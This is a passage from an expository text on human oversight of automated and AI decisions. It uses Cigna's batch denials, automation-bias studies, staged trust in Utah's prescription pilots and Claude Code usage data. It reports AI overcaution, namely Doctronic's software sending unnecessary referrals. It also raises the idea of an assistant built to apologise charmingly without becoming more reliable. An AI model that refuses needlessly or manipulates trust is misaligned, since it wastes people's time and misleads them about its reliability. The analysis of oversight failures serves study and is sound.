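In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Insurance laws in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

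Cigna's internal documents showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken about 30,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many claims they had handled.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have shown one. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

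The system made financial sense because a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the claims. Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without reviewing them. In 2014, it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A wrong denial therefore cost the patient a few hundred dollars and usually cost Cigna nothing. If the retailer calculates its deferral threshold from its own costs alone, it will have the same incentive to refuse small claims without review.

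Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny and that manual review would be inefficient.

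The reporting does not establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee later noted that patients in Cigna's plans under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That rate may not apply to the 300,000 denials, because the Medicare refusals came from a different process and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

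Patients sued in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that using PxDx broke this promise. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six named patients could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three, and the patients offered no evidence against this.

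For the others, the judge allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Courthouse News reports that he thought the plan's plain language conflicted with Cigna's reading that a doctor pushing a button was enough. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The ruling decided which claims could go ahead, so it did not settle what Cigna's doctors had done. In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million plan members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

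California has since tightened its insurance law with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and prohibits software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances.

None of the general rules described earlier governed the 2022 denials, but the reported practice is a good test of their wording.

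| Rule | Would signing 50 denials in ten seconds count as human involvement? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Probably not, because the denial draws strongly on the software's result |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Unclear. The doctor has the competence and the authority, but whether they have enough "support" is open to argument |
| UK Article 22A | Probably not, because the doctor considers nothing about the patient |
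| California's privacy rules | No, because the doctor does not analyse the output or any other information |

### Automation bias

Cigna's doctors had no time to disagree with the software, but people with more time also often follow wrong advice. Because of this tendency, called automation bias, a reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system did not flag it, like the planning officer who overlooks an unmarked signature.

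An experiment on mammograms shows how strongly automation bias can affect even specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced.

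Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group the advice was always correct, and for the other it contained deliberate errors in three cases. The group given correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21).

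The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. The trial still casts doubt on how much Article 14 can achieve by making overseers "aware" of automation bias, because these physicians had been taught about AI's weaknesses shortly beforehand.

Comparing the same people's judgments with and without AI advice separates the two effects better. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. This rate is much lower than the mammography figures suggest, probably in part because the experts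 had already made their own estimates.

Outside medicine, algorithmic advice sometimes has little effect on accuracy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people should pay cash bail. In about 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw a computer-generated risk score and recommendation. Seeing them did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so the researchers had to rely on statistical assumptions to estimate accuracy.

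### Loss of skill

Reviewers can resist bad advice only if they can do the task themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that this ability may fade. The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

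Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else that changed in the same months may have affected detection. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with and without AI. This was 74% more than before, and the heavier workload could also have reduced detection. Doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the highlighting was off, which would be easier to reverse. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. A randomised study that follows doctors for longer could distinguish these explanations.

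When clerks decide some refunds from start to finish to stay in practice, the retailer can also record their accuracy and notice a decline.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

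When people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI usually helped, but when the AI alone did better than people, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

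The losses were concentrated in tasks where people choose between options, as a reviewer does. In tasks where people create something, such as text, the combination seemed to produce gains, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Showing explanations or confidence did not significantly change the outcome.

Averages across such varied experiments are a poor guide to any one workplace. In most of the experiments, a person saw every case and then made the final choice. The meta-analysis hardly covers designs in which a retailer sends clerks only the cases where they are more accurate than the assistant.

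Later trials with physicians mostly fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only ordinary resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. A 2025 trial by many of the same researchers tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

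*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system designed to discuss each case with the clinician. The 70 clinicians scored 82% to 85% with it and 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the clinicians who used it. Physicians seem to be getting more from AI advice, but these trials do not show them doing better than the AI alone.

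All three trials used written cases, which contain every relevant fact in a form the AI can read. A real reviewer can phone the customer, examine the patient or notice that a document belongs to someone else. Reviewers in the trials therefore lacked one of their main advantages over the AI.

### Does required oversight excuse bad systems?

If reviewers often miss errors, a legal requirement for review may do harm by making a flawed system look safe. Green (2022) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 policies. Some policies prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that staff can override the software, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that evidence on human behaviour gives little reason to expect people to do what any of these policies require.

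He concludes that the policies offer a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt controversial systems they would otherwise struggle to justify. He also concludes that the policies shift responsibility, because the front-line worker takes the blame for a mistake while the agency that chose the system and the vendor that built it do not. Cigna's case fits the first conclusion if the reports are right, since a doctor's signature made a software match look like a medical decision.

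Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that tests support the planned human oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and approve or reject it.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as explaining a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing the process and taking responsibility. A clerk who rarely corrects the assistant may still give a refused customer a hearing. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn that lawmakers often fail to say which role they intend, and a person included only to absorb blame fits Green's description.

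Others accept Green's evidence but think better design can fix oversight. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, with measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and review of the overseers themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds does not meet this standard, because they lack at least the relevant information.

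These replies weaken the case for giving up on oversight, but Green does not propose that. They do not provide the evidence he demands, because a list of conditions does not show that a particular clerk in a particular queue catches errors. The dispute is therefore about whether reviewers catch errors in practice, which an organisation can measure.

### Judgement before advice

In ordinary review, the clerk sees the assistant's recommendation before she looks at the claim. The retailer could instead hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own decision. If the two agree, the decision stands. If they differ, she sees the assistant's reasons and decides again, or a second clerk decides.

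*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice, with 199 participants. Participants accepted wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a satisfaction survey could lead the retailer to remove a useful safeguard.

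Recording a judgement first also makes people reject more good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference may be due to chance.

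The benefit of recording a judgement first thus depends on the reviewer's accuracy. It should help with order mix-ups, where clerks are much more accurate than the assistant. On late parcels, where the assistant is nearly as accurate as the clerk, it adds work for little gain. It also takes longer, and a clerk with 29 seconds per claim will enter a guess.

The retailer can use the clerk's recorded first judgements to measure how often she would have been right on her own, whether or not recording them improves accuracy. It needs this information to decide which cases to send her.

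### Time, information and authority

Time alone does not guarantee careful review. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct estimates more often, but when they followed wrong advice, they seemed to move their estimates further towards it. In the treatment trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored higher, though it is unclear from the trial whether the extra time caused the improvement. An organisation can still rule out arrangements that leave reviewers too little time to read the file, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical file.

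*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied what professional radiologists saw when they read chest X-rays. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved their accuracy, but seeing an AI prediction did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave too little weight to the prediction and treated it as independent of what they saw in the image, so they counted the same evidence twice. The paper concludes that it would usually be better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

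This suggests that the retailer should show clerks information the assistant cannot use, such as notes from a phone call, instead of a longer explanation of its recommendation. Former Cigna doctors, by contrast, complained that the claims routed to them for denial lacked even basic information about the patient.

The evidence on authority comes from workplaces rather than experiments. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, published in the health publication STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said it used the tool as a guide and did not base coverage decisions on it. Staff were formally allowed to depart from the prediction, but a 1% target on a 20-day stay allows a difference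 of less than five hours either way.

The retailer should therefore check whether its incentives discourage overrides that its rules permit. If it scores clerks on claims closed per hour, spending three extra minutes justifying an override will lower their score. It could also ask for a reason on a sample of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always faster.

### Planted test cases

The retailer can test whether review works by mixing known errors into the ordinary queue and counting how many the clerks catch. Anthropic tested its testers this way with a dangerous command, and airport security software does it by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

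The retailer could take past claims on which the assistant's recommendation proved wrong, change the names and dates, and give clerks one a day without marking it as a test. The software must block any payment or letter that would result. The tests should also include some claims with correct recommendations, to measure how often clerks reject good advice.

Suppose the clerks catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 12/20 = 60%, but 20 cases leave a lot of room for chance. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

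*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/20) = 0.60 ± 0.21

or 39% to 81%. For a sample this small, an exact calculation is safer, and it gives roughly 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, clerks would catch 12 or more of 20 only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The retailer can rule out that clerks catch nearly everything, but it cannot tell whether they miss a fifth of the errors or almost two-thirds.

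If clerks catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. At six minutes each, 200 tests would take 20 hours of clerks' time. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between a 60% and an 80% catch rate, such as before and after a change to the screen, the retailer would need about 80 planted errors in each period. Twenty cases are far too few to compare individual clerks. Clerks will probably accept the tests more readily if the retailer tells them that it plants cases and does not use the results for discipline.

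Planting errors in a review queue to test reviewers will overstate their catch rate if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, such as a refund of €4,000 for a kettle. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of a very accurate system rarely sees an error, so a queue with many planted errors would make clerks look better than they are on a normal day.

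The same effect suggests that planted cases can improve review as well as measure it. In a later experiment, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of searches with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards, mainly because people became more willing to report a target. People also raised more false alarms. The retailer could give clerks a short practice set with feedback at the start of a shift and keep it separate from the unlabelled tests.

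### Reading the override rate

Many organisations track how often reviewers overrule the system, because the software records it automatically. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that job centre staff changed the category assigned by computer in fewer than one in 100 cases. Like the acceptance rate in the planning trial, this figure alone does not show how well staff judged the cases.

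A formula shows why the rate cannot settle this. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *k* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and *f* the share of right ones that they wrongly reject. The override rate is then

*o* = *ek* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The override rate depends on three unknowns: the assistant's error rate, the share of errors clerks catch, and the share of good recommendations they reject. A change in the override rate alone therefore doesn't show which of them changed. Suppose clerks override 4% of recommendations this month and 2% next month. If they catch 60% of errors and reject 1% of good recommendations in both months, the assistant's error rate fell from about 5% to under 2%. But the override rate would also fall from 4% to 2% if the error rate stayed at 5% and the clerks' catch rate fell from 60% to about 20%.

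The retailer can use planted cases to measure *k*, the share of wrong decisions that clerks override, and *f*, the share of correct decisions they override, and then solve for the error rate *e*. If clerks override 4% of all decisions, *f* is 1% and *k* is 60%, then *e* is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 5%, and clerks let wrong decisions through on about 2% of all reviewed claims. With 20 planted cases, the interval for *k* runs from 36% to 81%. The share of claims wrongly let through would be 5.5% at the lower end and 0.7% at the upper end.

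## How trust is established, extended and withdrawn

Once the retailer knows how often the assistant and the clerks are wrong, it can decide how much the assistant may do alone. Clerks and customers make a similar decision whenever they accept one of the assistant's answers, usually with much less information.

### What trust can rest on

The US state of Utah is publicly testing how far to trust an AI system. In January 2026 it began letting software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

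The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires patients to acknowledge several disclosures before the software handles a request. These cover the company's name and contact details, the fact that patients are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data, and where to complain. Patients learn who is responsible and how to object, but the disclosures don't include an error rate.

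Doctronic's own accuracy figure would not settle whether a patient should trust its AI. The company's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. After five months of the state's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The two figures come from different tasks, and in the other 9% of cases the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Still, a patient who had read the 99.2% figure would have expected closer agreement than 91%.

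People's own experience of a system seems more reliable than a company's claims, but it is usually a small sample. An assistant that gets 5% of claims wrong still has about a 1 in 13 chance of getting 50 in a row right. Experience also includes only the mistakes that come to light. If a customer gives up after a wrong refusal, the clerk never learns that the refusal was wrong.

Independent testers can check far more cases than any one user sees, and they have less reason to want a good result. Utah plans to have third-party evaluators oversee its newer healthcare pilots, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In Nolla Health's pilot of AI prescriptions for acne, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

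A test covers one version of a system, on the cases the testers chose, and reveals little about how people will use the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents, argues that pre-release testing could not have produced many of its findings.

Knowing that errors can be undone gives people a reason to use a system even when they don't know its error rate. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. One of Anthropic's own models classified the actions, and the estimate doesn't account for how much harm each could do. Someone also has to notice an error in time to reverse it. The retailer can reverse a wrong refusal only if the customer contests it. The Utah agreement preserves patients' right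 to sue, but while a lawsuit may compensate them for a harmful renewal, it does not undo it.

### A staged introduction

The retailer can gather its own evidence in four stages and give the assistant more authority at each. It should do this separately for each kind of claim, so that the assistant might settle claims for lost parcels on its own but only advise on claims for faulty electronics.

| Stage | What happens | What permits the next stage | What moves the assistant back |
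|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The assistant logs a recommendation that no clerk sees, and clerks decide as before | Where clerk and assistant differ, a second clerk finds the assistant right at least as often | Nothing to withdraw |
| Advises | The clerk sees the recommendation and decides | Clerks get more claims right than they did alone, and catch most planted errors | Clerks do worse than they did alone |
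| Acts with approval | The assistant prepares a payment or refusal, and a clerk approves it | Clerks who decide 300 of these claims without seeing the assistant's answer find no mistakes in its work | An action runs without a matching approval, or clerks stop catching planted errors |
| Acts alone | The assistant settles this kind of claim, and clerks check a random sample | Not applicable | Four mistakes in 100 sampled claims, or one payment to a wrong account |

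The silent stage takes little extra work because clerks are deciding the claims anyway. If the clerks and the assistant each get 5% of claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 95 claims in 1,000. A second clerk can settle those in less than ten hours. The comparison misses the two or three claims that both get wrong, or more if they tend to make the same mistakes.

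A silent trial, in which clerks can't see the assistant's recommendations, doesn't show what they will do once they can, so the assistant advises before it acts. Clerks' approvals are poor evidence of its accuracy because people approve nearly everything. A different clerk therefore has to decide a sample of cases without seeing the assistant's answers.

In the last stage, the retailer needs a trigger that detects a real rise in errors but rarely goes off by chance. Clerks who check 20 claims a day check 100 in a five-day week. With a true error rate of 1%, they would find four or more mistakes in about 2% of weeks, so a trigger set at four would give roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the same trigger would catch the rise in the first week about three times in four. A payment to a wrong account should stop the assistant at once, because it means a rule in code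 has failed.

Reducing the assistant's authority also takes staff. If it settles 300 lost-parcel claims a day and loses that authority overnight, clerks have 30 extra hours of work the next day. A retailer that has cut its team to match the assistant's best month will be reluctant to withdraw that authority, so it should decide beforehand which claims can wait.

### How Utah moves between stages

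Utah's prescription pilots extend trust in stages defined by specific figures. The Utah Department of Commerce has published terms for Legion, a second company, whose software renews psychiatric medication. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the physician's rate of agreement with the software must exceed 98%. The physician reviews the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

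The middle phase saves physicians no work, but patients no longer have to wait for them. In every phase of the pilot, the software sends patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy.

Nolla's stages are shorter. Physicians review prescriptions for its first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they are issued, and then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The software prescribes only creams and gels, so a mistake should do less harm. Two other companies in the programme need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This rule seems sound because it leaves the decision to someone who doesn't profit from reducing oversight.

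A deployer also has to define "agreement" before counting it. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail Legion's 98% threshold if a request for more information counts as disagreement, but might pass if it doesn't. Physicians in these reviews usually know what the software recommended, so some of their agreement may result from automation bias.

Doctronic's software was also sometimes too cautious. It sent 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals unnecessary, or about 9% of all requests. In about 6% of requests, the software recommended renewal when the physician wanted more information. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce the overcaution, which is reasonable, since an unnecessary referral takes some of a physician's time, while a bad renewal could injure a patient.

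Utah has withdrawn trust only in part. In April 2026 its medical licensing board, which had not been consulted, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state continued the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but its summary of Legion's terms gives figures for moving to a later stage and none for returning to an earlier one.

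### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose clerks check *n* lost-parcel claims and find no mistakes. If the assistant's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the retailer can rule out any error rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

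*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a retailer checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, by a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If it checks 3,000 and finds none, the rate is probably below 0.1%. At six minutes a claim, checking 300 claims takes 30 hours and checking 3,000 takes 300 hours.

The true rate could be anywhere from zero to the limit. But if the assistant handles 300 such claims a day, an error rate of 1% would mean three wrong outcomes a day, and 0.1% about two a week. That may be acceptable for €30 refunds but not for payments to a stranger's account. The retailer could not realistically check enough clean cases to show that such payments never happen, so it has to prevent them in code.

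The rule assumes that the checked claims are a random sample of those the assistant will handle. Three hundred claims from one quiet day are weaker evidence than ten a day for a month. It also assumes that clerks notice every mistake. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 300 claims supports an error rate below about 1.7%, because the rule's 1% limit has to be divided by 0.6.

The assistant as a whole would almost certainly fail this test. With 5% of its recommendations wrong, its chance of handling 300 claims without an error is about one in five million. It could realistically pass only on kinds of claim where its error rate is well below 5%, which is another reason to extend its authority one kind at a time.

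A retailer that tolerates an occasional mistake needs a larger sample. To support an error rate below 1%, it needs about 475 claims if it finds one mistake and 630 if it finds two. It should choose the sample size and the permitted number of mistakes in advance. If it restarts the count after each mistake until it gets 300 claims in a row without one, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

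By the same arithmetic, Utah's threshold of more than 98% agreement on 250 requests allows up to four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Its threshold of more than 99% on 1,000 requests allows up to nine, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. For Nolla, 100 prescriptions without a disagreement would support only the conclusion that the true rate is below 3%.

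The strength of the evidence from advance review also depends on how the state groups the cases. The draft agreement with Doctronic requires advance review for the first 250 patients, which averages little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs. A good record on blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants. Fortune (2026) reports instead that the requirement applies to the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would provide much stronger evidence.

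### What an update resets

An assistant's clean record applies to the model, instructions and tools it used and the mix of claims it handled. If any of these changes, part of the record stops applying.

A change in the mix of claims is the easiest change to handle. Suppose the assistant gets 14% of electronics claims wrong and 4% of all others. When electronics make up a tenth of claims, its overall error rate is 5%. If their share rises to 30% after Christmas, the overall rate becomes 7%, although the assistant is no worse at either kind. The retailer can recalculate the overall rate without new tests if it has kept separate records for each kind of claim. A new kind of product has no error record, so claims about it should start at the silent stage.

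A new model is harder to assess because it may be better on average and still make mistakes where the old one made none. The retailer can avoid starting again from zero by running the new model on 3,000 past claims with known outcomes, without letting it pay or refuse any. If the two versions differ on 60 claims, the retailer can compare both answers with the known outcomes to see where the new model is better and where it is worse.

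This replay can't show how a customer would have answered if a new model asked a different question. The stored claims also stop being a fair test if the retailer adjusts the assistant's instructions until it does well on them. A short period of running the assistant silently on new claims covers both problems.

The payment limits in code and the tests of the approval software remain valid, as long as the update didn't change them. The clerks' past catch rate may no longer apply, because the new model's mistakes could be harder to spot.

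A supplier can change the model without the deployer deciding to update it. The health-policy scholar Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep" in medical AI, where vendors make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original product received. The retailer should therefore require its supplier, by contract, to keep the model version fixed or give notice of changes, and should treat an unannounced change as a reason to move the assistant back a stage.

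### How users extend trust in practice

Individual users rarely work through anything like these stages. The best data on what they do instead come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. At the time, the coding agent asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

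Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between two of the user's messages. More experienced users interrupted in around 9%.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring approval of every action.

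Habit would produce similar figures, because people who have clicked "approve" hundreds of times may switch the prompts off out of tedium. Interruptions would then rise, because users who have turned off approvals can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request and have to interrupt it instead. The interruption figures exclude refused requests, so they don't show whether experienced users stop the agent more often overall. The Decoder summarises the same data by saying that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

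Users' reasons for interrupting offer limited support for Anthropic's view. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent this way in only about 3% of turns.

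The comparison also involves different groups of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

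Skill at the task is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and had a model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. People who know what they want may be able to delegate more safely. But the model rated users partly by whether they corrected the agent, so the expertise rating partly measures the oversight it might explain.

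The published data do not show whether users are watching the agent or acting out of habit. Researchers could test this by checking whether users interrupt more often when the agent is about to make a mistake, for example by planting errors in sessions with automatic approval. Anthropic notes that software is also a favourable case because people can test code before they rely on it. A refund clerk has no equivalent test. If the retailer lets each clerk decide when to stop checking, it will probably see the same pattern as Claude Code without knowing whether its clerks are watching or acting out of habit.

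### After a visible mistake

Trust tends to fall faster than it grows. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, a wrong answer reduced trust far more than a right answer increased it.

Who corrects an AI's mistake may affect how much people trust it afterwards. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a separate expert bot or a web page corrected the claim.

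| Who corrected the mistake | Trust in Drew, out of 7 | Drew's perceived expertise, out of 7 | Drop in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 points |
| An expert bot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 points |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 points |

All three corrections reduced the false belief by similar amounts, and the differences could be due to chance. Drew kept more trust when it corrected itself than when the correction came from outside. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to credibility, but they did not measure trust before the mistake and had no group without a correction. The experiment therefore does not show that self-correction restored the trust lost through the mistake.

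It is also doubtful whether the extra trust was deserved. The researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction, so Drew was equally reliable in every group. Yet one participant took the correction as a sign that Drew learns and updates its sources. Sen and Lee also cite an earlier study in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. A company could exploit this by designing an assistant to apologise charmingly without making it more reliable.

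The evidence on apologies and explanations is mixed. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake over rote or empathic ones, but disagreed about what was appropriate when a chatbot made something up. The experiment measured preferences and did not include a condition without an apology, so it can't show that apologising restores trust.

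Research on robots gives conflicting advice on how to explain a mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which robots that took the blame kept more trust than robots that denied it, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites another in which blaming outside factors worked best. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect when mistakes repeat, and a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair would have. The retailer should therefore tell a customer "this won't happen again" only if it has changed something to make that true.

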